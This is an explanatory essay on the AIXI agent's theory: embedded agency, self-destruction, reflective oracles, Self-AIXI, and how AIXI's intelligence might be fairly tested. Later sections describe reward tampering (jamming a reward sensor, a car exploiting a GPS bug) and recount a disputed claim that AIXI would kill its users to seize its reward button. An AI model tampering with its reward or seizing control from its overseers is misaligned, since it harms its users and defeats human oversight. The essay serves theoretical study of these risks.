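According to a comment by Wyeth, Hutter thinks the anvil problem will not matter in practice. Just as a person writing on paper sees the words appear and her own hand holding the pen, AIXI could watch itself through its camera and learn how its hardware works, though possibly not the part that makes its choices and records them. Wyeth also reports that Hutter likes to point out that many people have believed in a soul separate from the body and mostly got along fine, and a commenter on Bensinger's essay added that religious people still wear helmets.

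An anonymous AIXI specialist who replied to Bensinger sees no real difference, for the purpose of choosing actions, between having no more observations and seeing "black" forever with a fixed reward, and AIXI has hypotheses that predict the second. AIXI may not know that anvils are dangerous before it has learned anything about them, but the same is true of any learner. He concedes that AIXI cannot fully understand its own workings, but doubts that any agent can.

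He also argues that AIXI can reason about damage to its chip. Suppose that from cycle 718 onwards, a fault makes the robot stretch out its right arm whenever AIXI chooses the left. AIXI believes it chose left, sees the right arm move, and concludes that "left" now moves the right arm. AIXI can learn this because an environment whose rules change in cycle 718 is another program. The same argument applies to any fault that changes the actions in a computable way.

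A commenter imagined AIXI noticing a large computer, BRAIN, whose outputs always match AIXI's own actions. AIXI suspects that its actions affect the world only through BRAIN, and tests this by making a trivial change to BRAIN when nothing important is at stake. Once it confirms this, it has a reason to protect BRAIN, because without BRAIN it could not influence its rewards. Bensinger called the scenario reasonable but said that AIXI would still see BRAIN as a tool, and that people take more care with something they think is themselves than with a useful toy. The commenter replied that losing all influence over one's percepts is reason enough to be careful.

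The commenter has the stronger argument about destruction. A pilot who controls the only drone that can earn her money will look after it without believing that she is the drone. But she can care what happens to it only if she can find out that it can break, and AIXI has to learn the same about BRAIN without breaking it.

### When something overrides AIXI's actions

Wyeth's proposal for teaching AIXI that it has a body depends on a detail that AIXI's definition leaves open. The formula determines what AIXI does after any history it could have produced itself, but not how it should interpret a history in which something forced it to take an action it would not have chosen.

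The natural extension is to let AIXI remember the action that occurred and continue from there. Wyeth compares this to watching a clumsy friend play a video game and then taking over the controller. AIXI learns nothing about the rules of the game from how badly the friend plays. If engineers use an electrode in its chip to make it press right when it would have pressed left, AIXI records "right" and the usual result of pressing right, so it learns nothing about electrodes.

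In Wyeth's alternative, AIXI stores only its percepts and recomputes which actions it would have chosen. It then records "left" alongside a picture of an electrode in the chip and the arm pressing right. This leaves only programs in which electrodes can affect the arm. AIXI learns that certain physical events in a particular box change what its choices accomplish.

Wyeth proves that this version handles such interference as well as AIXI handles anything. Let μ be the environment, *f* a computable rule by which something alters the agent's actions, and μ<sub>f</sub> an environment that behaves like μ with the alterations built into its laws. If π is the policy of the new version and f∘π is the same policy after the alterations, then

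$$V^{f\circ\pi}_{\mu}=V^{\pi}_{\mu_f}.$$

If something overrides AIXI's actions, AIXI can therefore expect exactly the reward it would get in a world where the override is a law of nature. That world is computable if μ and *f* are computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses.

Before giving AIXI a strong robot arm, engineers could interfere with its chip in small, harmless ways, such as with an electrode. A short description of the chip's physics would explain what AIXI sees when they do this, and would also imply that an anvil dropped on the chip would interfere with it far more. AIXI would expect that interference to be permanent, perhaps with no further reward, so it would avoid dropping the anvil without having to believe that the chip produces its choices.

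The last part of this is argued rather than proved, and Wyeth says it is well supported only for a very good approximation of AIXI. The theorem covers altered actions but not altered memories of percepts. Wyeth could not prove that such an agent would want more computing power, because he does not know whether it would treat its earlier, poorer choices as a kind of interference. A commenter thought upgrades might be harder to predict than damage, and Wyeth agreed. An agent can roughly predict what a slower version of itself would do, but if it could predict what a much cleverer version would do, it would hardly need the upgrade. It therefore looks easier to teach an agent to protect itself than to improve itself.

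### A trade that AIXItl cannot make

Soares gives an example in which AIXItl fails because of its body, and no amount of training helps. The example is set in Botworld, a simulated grid where each robot carries a computer with numbered memory registers that other robots can read.

The grid has two cells, and a game lasts five steps. A robot called Rob starts in the left cell with cargo worth $1, and another called Omega starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. Rob's program earns the value of whatever is in the left cell at the end, if Rob is there. Rob can't take Omega's cargo by force. Omega will drop its cargo in the third step, but only if it can see beforehand that Rob will drop his.

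Omega won't simulate Rob's program, which may be enormous. It looks only at Rob's first eight registers, which must contain a simple program that drops the cargo and then waits. Rob may use his other registers as he likes. To win, he moves right in the first step and shows Omega the required program. Both robots drop their cargo in the third step. Rob then returns to his normal program, picks up the $100 in the fourth step, and carries it home in the fifth.

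A short program written for this game wins every time, but AIXItl never wins, even if Rob plays repeatedly and keeps his memory between rounds. AIXItl controls only the register that holds Rob's next action, and its own program occupies the others, so it can't put a different program in the first eight registers, even by accident. Soares says that AIXI would fail for the same reason in an uncomputable Botworld.

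In a second game, Rob and Omega get 2 each if both cooperate. Rob can exploit Omega to get 3 and leave it with nothing, but working out how takes a long calculation. Omega can feel the heat from Rob's computer and defects if the computer gets warm, which leaves both with 1. In Rob's place, AIXItl would always run hot because it can't stop searching through programs, so Omega would defect.

Some commenters thought the games were unfair. They argued that the short winning program succeeds because its author knew the rules, and that a learner free to rewrite its own code would probably break itself before it learned them. They added that people would fail too, because they can't rewrite their brains at will or stop them from giving off heat. Soares replied that an ideal agent should win whether or not people can.

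Another objection blames the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, Rob, since no program can win with a robot that can't move right. One commenter proposed making each of AIXItl's actions a complete program for Rob. Rob would save a copy of AIXItl in its spare registers, run the new program, and then restore the copy. AIXItl could then in principle meet Omega's demand, but it still wouldn't identify the copy as itself or as something it needed to protect.

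This objection is largely right about the trade. AIXItl could predict that Omega trades with robots whose registers look a certain way, and still have no action that would make its own registers look that way. But Soares set out to refute the claim that AIXItl is superior to every other agent within the same limits, and he succeeds for agents that are part of their environment. In such a world, an agent's code and waste heat affect what happens, but Hutter's theorem accounts only for its chosen actions.

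### Death as missing probability

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that print percepts for a while and then never print another, so it is not quite accurate to describe AIXI as unable to consider an end to its percepts. If programs with 30 per cent of the weight print nothing more once the anvil drops, the probabilities of all the possible next percepts add up to only 0.7.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.3 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. For a history h, an action a and possible percepts e, the chance of death is

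$$L(h,a)=1-\sum_e \nu(e\mid h,a),$$

where ν stands for the environment or the agent's mixture of hypotheses. Without a percept to answer, the agent can do nothing more. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises reward behaves exactly as if it had entered a state where it receives a reward of 0 forever. This supports the specialist's remark that silence and an endless blank are the same for the purpose of choosing, provided that the blank comes with a reward of 0.

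The range of the rewards then determines whether the agent avoids death or seeks it, even though adding the same number to every reward normally doesn't change what an agent does. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and an agent that knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it, as long as another action has a positive expected reward. If the rewards lie between −1 and 0, death is the best possible outcome, and the agent seeks it.

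An example from Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, shows the effect. One action always pays 1. The other pays 2, but each time there is a 50 per cent chance that the world ends before the payment arrives. Each cycle counts half as much as the one before, starting at one half. Always playing safe is worth 1, and always taking the risk is worth

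$$2\left(\tfrac14+\tfrac1{16}+\tfrac1{64}+\cdots\right)=\tfrac23,$$

so the agent plays safe. Now subtract 2 from both payments. Playing safe pays −1 per cycle and is worth −1 in total, while taking the risk is worth 0 whether or not the agent survives. The agent takes the risk.

Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this to make an agent that destroys itself once it is capable enough to be dangerous. They admit that a suicidal agent would itself be a safety risk.

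Unlike an agent that knows its environment, AIXI has to estimate its risk of dying, and it becomes more confident that it is safe as it survives. Suppose it lives in a world with a 10 per cent risk of death in each cycle, and starts by giving equal weight to that world and to a safe one that produces the same percepts. Each cycle it survives multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.9. After 50 cycles, AIXI favours the safe world by nearly 200 to 1, though the risk in each cycle is still 10 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that, along the actual history of its actions and percepts, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying approaches zero whatever the true risk is.

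This conclusion is more reasonable than it sounds, since anyone who had survived 50 such cycles would have the same evidence, and only about one agent in 200 would survive that long. It also doesn't apply to risks that AIXI has never taken. If jumping off a cliff means certain death and AIXI never jumps, its survival is no evidence that jumping is safe, so it can go on believing forever that a jump would kill it.

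Wyeth and Hutter question whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. A program that stops printing may have failed as a predictor, and they know of no strong argument that such failures tend to coincide with the agent's destruction. They consider it just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance about what comes next. An agent can then keep a family of probability distributions, one for every way of dividing the missing probability among the possible futures.

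The Choquet integral, a method from the theory of imprecise probability, in effect assumes the least favourable way of filling the gap. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as treating silence as death. The two approaches can give different values when every reward shifts by the same amount. In the example, subtracting 2 from every possible reward also lowers the worst reward from 0 to −2. An agent using the Choquet integral now values the risky course at −4/3 and the safe one at −1, so it still chooses the safe one. The suicidal behaviour therefore comes from treating silence as a fixed reward of 0, and AIXI does not need to have it. Designers who prefer to treat silence as death can instead specify directly how good or bad each shortened life is.

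### Whether AIXI would drop the anvil

Nobody has proved that AIXI would destroy itself. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to prove that the failures critics commonly attribute to AIXI occur, but they concentrate on a variant called Joint AIXI, which predicts its own actions along with its percepts. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives an example of these failures, in which Joint AIXI can't learn certain sequences chosen to defeat it, but this doesn't show what AIXI itself would do with an anvil.

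A rough calculation shows what the decision depends on. Scale rewards so that the most AIXI could still collect is 1 and the least is 0. Let V be the reward it expects if it leaves the anvil alone, and let w be the share of its hypotheses in which dropping the anvil ends all reward. Even if every other hypothesis promised the maximum, dropping the anvil would be worth at most 1 − w. AIXI therefore leaves it alone whenever

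$$w>1-V.$$

An AIXI that expects a reward of 0.9 needs only a 10 per cent suspicion of harm to avoid a risky action. One that expects 0.2 may need 80 per cent, so an AIXI that expects less reward is more likely to gamble. Neither would take the risk out of curiosity alone, because AIXI values information only for the reward it may bring.

The value of w depends on AIXI's experience and on its universal machine. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors show how much the machine can matter. If the dogma is the sequence of motor commands that drops the anvil, AIXI follows it, as long as it would expect even a little reward from those commands on the ordinary machine. If the dogma is instead a policy of never touching anvils, AIXI may never touch one. It is therefore wrong to say without qualification that AIXI will destroy itself or that it never will.

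AIXI has no guarantee of survival, but no other agent has one either. Two worlds can look the same until the agent has to pull one of two levers, with the left lever fatal in one world and the right lever fatal in the other, so no policy can guarantee survival in both. To hold this against AIXI in particular, a critic would have to show that an agent with a model of itself would survive in ordinary worlds where AIXI, with the same experience, would not.

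The claim that AIXI can never represent its own destruction is true only in a narrow sense. AIXI can represent a crushed computer, percepts that stop, actions that no longer have any effect, and the loss of all further reward, but it can't represent the crushed computer as the thing that was choosing. To predict what an anvil would do to it, AIXI therefore needs a law connecting that computer with AIXI's percepts and actions, and it has to learn this law from incidents such as the electrode in its chip. A person who already believes her thoughts take place in her brain can work out what the anvil would do before anyone has interfered with her brain.

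## Versions of AIXI that can model themselves

AIXI cannot model itself as something an anvil could crush, so the obvious fix is to give it hypotheses that include the agent. If an agent could keep Solomonoff's method of prediction without having AIXI's blind spots, the problem would be how AIXI uses the predictions rather than the predictions themselves.

### Why AIXI is missing from its own list

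AIXI considers every program, but it is not among them itself, because no program computes its choices. Other learning agents have the same problem on a smaller scale. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) notes that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment. If it weighs a list of possible opponents and then picks the best reply, its own policy tends not to be on that list.

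Prediction alone doesn't cause this. Solomonoff's predictor averages over all programs, and a single program can reproduce that average by filling the universal machine's program tape with coin tosses and running the result. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, mentions an even simpler method for a list that doesn't contain its own average, which is to add the average to the list and scale down the other weights. The new average equals the old one, because mixing an average with itself changes nothing.

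Unlike an average, a best reply may change once it is added to the list. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes what happens if two agents, each unsure of the other's policy, try to extend their lists in this way. Suppose agent 2's list lacks agent 1's best policy. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs, which may change agent 2's best policy. Agent 1 then has to add that new policy to its list, which may change agent 1's best policy again, and so on. To avoid this, the agents need a list that already contains the best replies to the policies on it.

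Game theorists call the search for such a list the grain-of-truth problem, after a 1993 result by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer. In an infinitely repeated game, players learn to predict one another and approach a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

Small lists of this kind are easy to find. One example, for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, contains every policy that cooperates until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects for ever. It also contains the policy with no fixed round, which never defects first. A player who expects such an opponent to defect in round 50 may do best to defect from round 49, and that policy is also on the list. Two such players either cooperate for ever or eventually both defect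 for ever. But if tit for tat is added, the best reply is no longer on the list. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), it took 22 years to find a rich list that works, and in the meantime several papers proved that lists with various attractive properties cannot exist.

### An oracle that may toss a coin

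The solution came from work on players who know each other's source code. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, use the game of Matching Pennies, in which each player shows heads or tails. The first player wins if the coins match; otherwise the second wins. If both players are programs that predict each other by running each other's code, neither finishes. No other method would let two deterministic players both predict correctly, because the loser would have made the other choice. A halting oracle doesn't help, since it cannot in general predict machines that consult a halting oracle themselves.

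A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Does this program print 1 with probability greater than p?", where the program may itself consult the oracle. The oracle always answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability q, the program prints 1 with probability 1 − q. If 1 − q were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes, so the program would never print 1, which is a contradiction. If 1 − q were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no, so the program would always print 1, which is also a contradiction. The only consistent value is q = 1/2, so the program prints 1 half the time.

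If the threshold is 0.9 instead, the same reasoning gives q = 0.1, so the oracle answers yes 10% of the time and the program prints 1 90% of the time. A reflective oracle must be consistent in this way for all programs at once, and Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such an oracle exists.

Suppose a program prints 1 with probability 0.3, prints 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle may divide the remaining 0.2 between the two symbols in any proportion, so it can treat the chance of a 1 as anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle's answers therefore don't reveal in general whether a program stops.

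Leike and colleagues also prove that some reflective oracle is limit computable. Their procedure lists all questions and chooses tentative answers to the first *k*, rounding each probability to a multiple of 2<sup>−k</sup>. It then runs the programs those questions are about for *k* steps to look for contradictions. If it finds none, it adds the next question and rounds more finely. If every extension leads to a contradiction, it revises an earlier choice. Each stage has only finitely many options, so the procedure returns to it only finitely often, and the answers converge.

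With a reflective oracle, an agent can choose between two actions by asking a single question. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that prints 1 with probability

$$\frac{u_1-u_0+1}{2}$$

and asks whether this is more than 1/2. In one of Fallenstein and colleagues' examples, action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15. If $20 counts as a utility of 1, the probability is 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. The method still works when the environment contains other agents of the same kind, because no agent has to run another to the end before it can choose.

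Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In Matching Pennies, each agent shows heads half the time. But in a single round of the clone game, both agents defect, even though each has a complete copy of itself in its model of the world. Each agent holds the copy's move fixed while it compares its own options, as AIXI does when it has a perfect model of its opponent.

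Sharing an oracle does help copies in games that reward them for choosing differently. The oracle answers each copy independently, even when they ask the same question, and its only consistent answer in these games is a fair coin toss. The copies therefore choose differently half the time, which exact deterministic copies never do.

These agents can also represent their own destruction, because they assign utility to descriptions of what happens in the world rather than to rewards that arrive on an input channel, and a description can include the agent's own crushed computer. However, the designers supply the agent's model of the world, including the consequences of replacing its output signal with each possible action, so the agent doesn't have to discover that it has a body.

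### Hypotheses that include other learners

Leike and colleagues use a reflective oracle to build an agent that does have to learn. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a coin-tossing program can produce using one fixed reflective oracle. The weighted average of these environments is itself one of them, and a program with the same oracle can follow the best policy for any of them. An environment that contains another agent of this kind is therefore also among the hypotheses, which solves the grain-of-truth problem.

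Having the right hypothesis is still not enough to play well. Leike and colleagues show this with two agents that play Matching Pennies without knowing the game. Each has a dogmatic prior that makes it expect zero reward forever if it departs from a set pattern of play. The first agent repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two rounds in three, while the second always shows heads and wins one in three. The first would win every round by always showing heads, and the second would win two rounds in three by always showing tails. But their priors keep them from switching, so they never reach an equilibrium.

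Thompson sampling avoids this. From time to time, the agent picks an environment at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were certain of that environment. It therefore explores actions that an agent maximising its expected reward might consider too dangerous. If all the agents use Thompson sampling, each one's chance of playing a nearly best reply approaches 1 in every computable game, even if nobody told them the rules. Exploration can be harmful, though. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents that meet certain stricter standards of eventual success are sure to die, but Thompson sampling is only known to meet a weaker standard.

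Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, found that it had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the players know the game and maximise expected reward without added exploration. They supply the proof and show that players need not know that their opponents also learn by Bayes's rule.

Their result is surprising because such players can approach an equilibrium that requires them to act randomly. A player in Matching Pennies has no reason to randomise unless heads and tails have exactly the same expected reward, which looks like an impossible coincidence. An earlier impossibility proof used this idea by adding small random amounts to the payoffs, so that exact ties almost never occur. Wyeth and colleagues argue that the reflective oracle can still make the two expected rewards exactly equal, because it influences the players'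 beliefs when it assigns the missing probability of programs that never print.

An equilibrium need not be cooperative. In an infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, permanent mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and if the players care enough about the future, so is cooperation backed by a threat to defect. The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium two copies will reach.

The most doubtful assumption is that all the players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues say this is hard to justify, though they speculate that members of a common culture might share something similar. Different oracles can correspond to different equilibria, so sharing an oracle already settles part of what the players would otherwise need to coordinate.

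The oracle also removes one way to represent death. If a program stops printing after an anvil falls, AIXI's probabilities for the next percept sum to less than one, and Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as its chance of dying. The oracle divides that probability among the possible percepts, so every hypothesis always predicts another percept. The agent can still expect endless blank percepts with zero reward. Its actions remain inputs to its hypotheses, as they do for AIXI, so even though it can fully model its opponent, it has no hypothesis about what produces its own choices.

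### Predicting one's own actions

Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2023, keeps its weighted list of policies alongside a weighted list of environments. Let ζ be the average over policies and ξ the average over environments. After a history h, Self-AIXI chooses

$$\arg\max_a Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where Q is the expected reward for taking action a now and then behaving as ζ predicts. AIXI instead assumes that it will make the best choice at every later step.

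In the toy world with two buttons, suppose Self-AIXI has no idea which button it will press in the second step and gives each a probability of 1/2. It then values starting with left at 14/11 and starting with right at 7/11, while AIXI values them at 19/11 and 12/11. Both agents press left. In the second step, Self-AIXI compares the buttons again and presses the better one, so its true expected total is 19/11 rather than the 14/11 it estimated. Over a longer life, it would see itself choose well and learn to expect this.

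Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's under two conditions, one of which is that Self-AIXI's list of policies includes its own. Satisfying this condition is the grain-of-truth problem again. Catt and colleagues did not construct an interesting list that satisfies it, but Wyeth and colleagues later constructed one using a reflective oracle.

The other condition concerns actions that Self-AIXI avoids. Suppose that in every round it can take a reward of 0.6 or enter a room with two buttons, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing. It knows which button gives the reward, but it expects to press the wrong one half the time. Ignoring any discount for delay, it values the room at 0.5 and takes the 0.6. If it never enters the room, it may never learn that it would press the right button. The condition rules out such cases by requiring that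 the agent's expected shortfall from the best possible reward be not much greater after actions it avoids than after those it takes. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth and colleagues call the condition "slightly unnatural" and point out that nobody has shown that it holds for any combination of policies and environments. So it is still uncertain whether Self-AIXI always comes to perform as well as AIXI.

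Self-prediction seems useful in practice. Catt and colleagues built approximations of AIXI and Self-AIXI with context-tree weighting and a search that samples possible futures. The Self-AIXI version did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

Self-AIXI has no special advantage against a copy of itself. It treats its action as evidence about what it will do later, but not about what the other player will do, because its list of policies is separate from its list of environments. In a single round, it cooperates or defects under the same conditions as AIXI.

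Self-AIXI avoids one assumption that Bensinger criticised, that the agent will always keep choosing well from an intact memory. Suppose its recorded actions have been erratic whenever its chip was hot. Self-AIXI would then give more weight to policies that become erratic in the heat, so it would expect less reward after overheating and would have a reason to keep its chip cool. But it would have to learn this from its own record, because studying other chips would improve only its beliefs about the environment.

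### The agent inside its universe

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces the two separate lists with a single list of hypotheses, each a "universe" that produces the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent's action can then be evidence about anything else in the universe, including another player.

Suppose an agent in the clone game considers two universes equally likely. In the first, it and its copy both run a program that cooperates, and in the second, both run a program that defects. If the agent imagines cooperating, only the first universe remains possible, so cooperation is worth 3. If it imagines defecting, only the second remains, so defection is worth 1, and the agent cooperates. AIXI would expect the other player to cooperate with probability one half whatever AIXI did, so it would defect.

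The Solomonoff prior gives an agent a reason to take seriously universes that contain copies of it. If an agent's program is 1,000 bits long, specifying two unrelated agents of that length takes about 2,000 bits. Specifying two copies takes 1,000 bits plus perhaps 20 for an instruction to use the program twice, so a universe with two copies starts with about 2<sup>980</sup> times the weight of an otherwise identical universe with two particular unrelated agents. The paper proves that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. Agents can also be similar without being exact copies, for example because they descend from the same base model or independently found similar solutions to the same problem.

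However, no ordinary program can describe a universe that contains this agent, for the same reason that none can compute AIXI. The paper therefore constructs an alternative to a reflective oracle, a predictor called the Reflective Universal Inductor, and proves that it exists. This predictor can consistently model universes that contain agents using the same predictor. No computer can run it exactly, since it covers all computable universes, and its existence does not by itself show that a computer could approximate it. The original existence proof for reflective oracles also gave no way to approximate them, and the limit-computable construction came a year later.

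The claim about cooperation depends on what the agents believe. The paper proves that agents with a grain of truth approach a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one given its beliefs, including those about how similar the other agents are to it. They approach an equilibrium based on their true similarities only under additional conditions. An agent cooperates with a copy of itself if it recognises the copy as a copy.

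Otherwise, two copies could perhaps keep defecting. After defecting a thousand times, an agent may be almost certain that it will defect again. Its expectations about cooperating then depend on a few universes with very little weight. If most of that weight belongs to universes in which it cooperates by mistake while its copy still defects, it has no reason to cooperate. A subjective equilibrium allows such beliefs.

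An embedded agent may also wrongly treat its actions as evidence, as Everitt and colleagues' evidential agents did when they refused to pet the kitten.

Embedded agents come closest to representing their own destruction. The universes such an agent considers can include the physics of the computer that chooses its actions, and the same physical laws can imply that an anvil would end both its actions and its percepts. The agent can therefore apply what it learns from watching other computers break to its own. Whether it avoids the anvil depends on how it values a sequence of actions and percepts that ends, just as whether AIXI avoids death depends on the range of its rewards.

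### Where the fault lies

The table compares these agents with AIXI. The second column covers a single round of the clone game, because AIXI and several of the other agents may learn to cooperate when the game is repeated.

| Agent | Cooperates with a copy in one round? | Can represent its own destruction? | Can a computer approach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Only if it gives enough weight to the mirror hypothesis | As a loss of percepts, control or reward | Yes, for nearly optimal choices over a fixed lifetime |
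| Fallenstein and colleagues' agents | No | Yes, in a model that its designers supply | Yes, with a suitable reflective oracle |
| Learning agents with a shared oracle | As AIXI | As a loss of control or reward, but not as silence | Yes, with a suitable reflective oracle |
| Self-AIXI | As AIXI | As AIXI, and it can also predict that its own choices will get worse | Yes, with a suitable reflective oracle |
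| Embedded agents | Yes, if they recognise the copy | Yes, as the end of their actions and percepts | Existence proved, which does not settle the question |

AIXI has trouble cooperating with a copy and representing its own body because its hypotheses treat its actions as inputs and because it doesn't use its choice as evidence about the world. Solomonoff's way of predicting does not in itself prevent either, since embedded agents also give simpler hypotheses more weight and update those weights by Bayes's rule. In the clone game, the preference for short programs helps the agent cooperate because it favours universes that contain copies.

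Induction over ordinary programs causes part of the problem. A list of ordinary programs doesn't contain an agent that uses its predictions to choose the best action, so an oracle or a similar device is needed to include it. These repairs still don't settle which universal machine to use. Leike and colleagues' two players had a reflective oracle and hypotheses that included each other, but their dogmatic priors still made them repeat the same losing moves forever.

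## What a demonstration of stupidity would have to show

Two players that repeat the same losing moves forever look stupid, even though each chooses the best move given its beliefs. A critic could cite them as proof that such agents are stupid, and a defender could blame their unlucky priors. When Legg asked in 2008 whether anyone had proved AIXI stupid, neither he nor Yudkowsky said what a proof would have to establish. Five years earlier, Yudkowsky had set two rules for the clone game: only reward would count, and a human with the same resources had to win. An argument can follow both rules without establishing anything about AIXI's intelligence.

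### Arguing from the formula

Any claim about what AIXI does has to follow from its definition, because descriptions in English raise expectations that the formula may not support. The formula includes reward but not survival, so whether AIXI guards its computer depends on what it has learned about the computer and on the range of its rewards. Someone who hears that AIXI "wants to survive" will expect it to guard the computer in any case.

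The definition also leaves some choices open, including the universal machine and the length of the agent's life. A proof should hold for all such choices or specify which ones it assumes. Otherwise a critic could pick a machine with a dogmatic prior, show that AIXI does something absurd on it, and present this as true of AIXI in general. Results about a variant, such as Wyeth and Hutter's results for Joint AIXI, also need a further argument before they apply to AIXI itself.

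### More reward for a rival

AIXI is defined to collect reward, so reward has to be the measure of its success. Otherwise, a critic could call AIXI stupid merely for being dangerous.

"Reward" can mean two things, however. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the inner reward, which depends on the true state of the world, from the observed reward, which is the number that reaches the agent. If ř is the inner reward, the observed reward is

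$$r=d(\check r),$$

where *d* stands for whatever happens to the signal on the way. A working sensor changes nothing, but if the agent has jammed the sensor, *d* may return 1 whatever the inner reward is. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

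AIXI's formula adds up observed rewards. If doing the task as intended yields an observed reward of 0.7 per cycle, AIXI collects 70 in 100 cycles. With the sensor jammed at 1, it collects 100, even if the inner reward is 0 throughout.

A low reward is a failure only if some other agent could have earned more, since some environments give no reward whatever an agent does. The other agent must also have the same resources and experience. Otherwise, a program written for one game could beat any learner in the first round.

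For AIXItl, "the same resources" could mean the limits l and t on each candidate program or the far larger total that AIXItl uses to run them all. A rival that needs more than t steps could show that AIXItl wastes computing time, but it could not refute Hutter's optimality theorem, which covers only rivals within l and t.

### Mistakes that outlast learning

Any agent that starts without knowledge will make mistakes. In the toy world with two buttons, AIXI loses one unit of reward if program B is the true environment, and then it switches. If the same world continued for m cycles, the loss would average 1/m per cycle, which shrinks towards zero. A lasting failure leaves a gap that doesn't shrink. Let V be the total reward in the first m cycles and π the rival. The demonstration should then show that, for some fixed c,

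$$\frac{V^{\pi}_m-V^{\text{AIXI}}_m}{m}\;\ge\;c\;>\;0$$

however large m becomes. This condition stops critics from treating a beginner's error as a permanent defect.

Fatal mistakes need a separate test, because an agent that dies in its first cycle can never catch up with its rival, even if a little more experience would have saved it. A fair test gives both agents the same long and varied experience before the dangerous choice, and counts against AIXI only if the rival then chooses better.

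### A trap for every agent

An example in Bill Hibbard's *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) meets nearly all these conditions but shows nothing about AIXI's intelligence. Hibbard uses a finite table of AIXI's possible behaviour in its first n cycles to define an environment that, in each of those cycles, gives AIXI a reward of 0 and another agent a reward of 1.

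The simplest version has two buttons and no observations apart from the reward. The environment contains a list of the buttons AIXI would press over n cycles if every earlier press had paid nothing. In each cycle, the environment pays 0 if the agent presses the listed button and 1 if it presses the other one.

AIXI presses the first button on the list and gets 0. The second entry is the button AIXI presses in exactly this situation, so it gets 0 again, and this continues for n cycles. If the list begins left, left, right, left, a rival that presses right, right, left, right collects the full reward. Nobody can work out the entries, but the list is finite, so some program contains it.

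The result follows from the definition, is based only on reward, and allows a trivially simple rival to win. The trap can last a million cycles. If AIXI's lifetime is infinite, the trap can't last forever, because AIXI would eventually consider the other button worth trying, by the same argument that shows AIXI is uncomputable. But if its lifetime is fixed, the list can cover all of it.

The same construction works against the rival and against people. An environment that contains the rival's presses can predict them all and give the rival no reward, and AIXI may do well there. For people, suppose a machine gives someone one point for each press it fails to predict. If it predicts 60 per cent of presses correctly, the person averages 0.4 points per press, while a coin would average 0.5. If human choices are fully determined by earlier events, a table of someone's next thousand presses exists,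 and a machine that contained it would give that person no points.

Acting at random gives an agent only limited protection. With k buttons, the least likely next press has a probability of at most 1/k, because the probabilities add up to 1. If the environment rewards only that button, the agent averages at most 1/k per cycle, while a rival that happens to press it every time receives 1. With ten buttons, even an agent that chooses uniformly at random averages only a tenth of the rival's reward.

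Hibbard also proves a "no free lunch" theorem for environments that are finite state machines and can never return to an earlier state. If all such environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent scores exactly the average of the possible rewards, because for each environment that gives low rewards for an agent's actions, another gives high rewards for the same actions.

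A fair test therefore can't depend on a list of one contestant's choices. "Play against a copy of yourself" is acceptable because the same rule applies to everyone. One could also turn Hibbard's trap into a general rule that gives every contestant no reward for doing what it was predicted to do. That would be fair, but no predictable agent could win, so there would be no rival to compare with AIXI.

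### What Hutter said about the button

Suppose a person rewards AIXI by pressing a button. AIXI might get more reward by taking control of the button than by doing what the person wants.

In 2012, Yudkowsky wrote on LessWrong that after talking to people at his research organisation, the Singularity Institute, Hutter had realised that AIXI "would kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". A commenter who knew Hutter slightly asked him about it and posted his reply: "I never said that. These are mainly open questions." A colleague of Yudkowsky's remembered overhearing a similar conversation, but with Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher.

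Yudkowsky agreed that the commenter should publish the denial and accepted that he might have misremembered. But he still recalled that Hutter had responded to the worry with an equation for a variant of AIXI that gives very little weight to the future. That variant would stay in its box and press its button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds.

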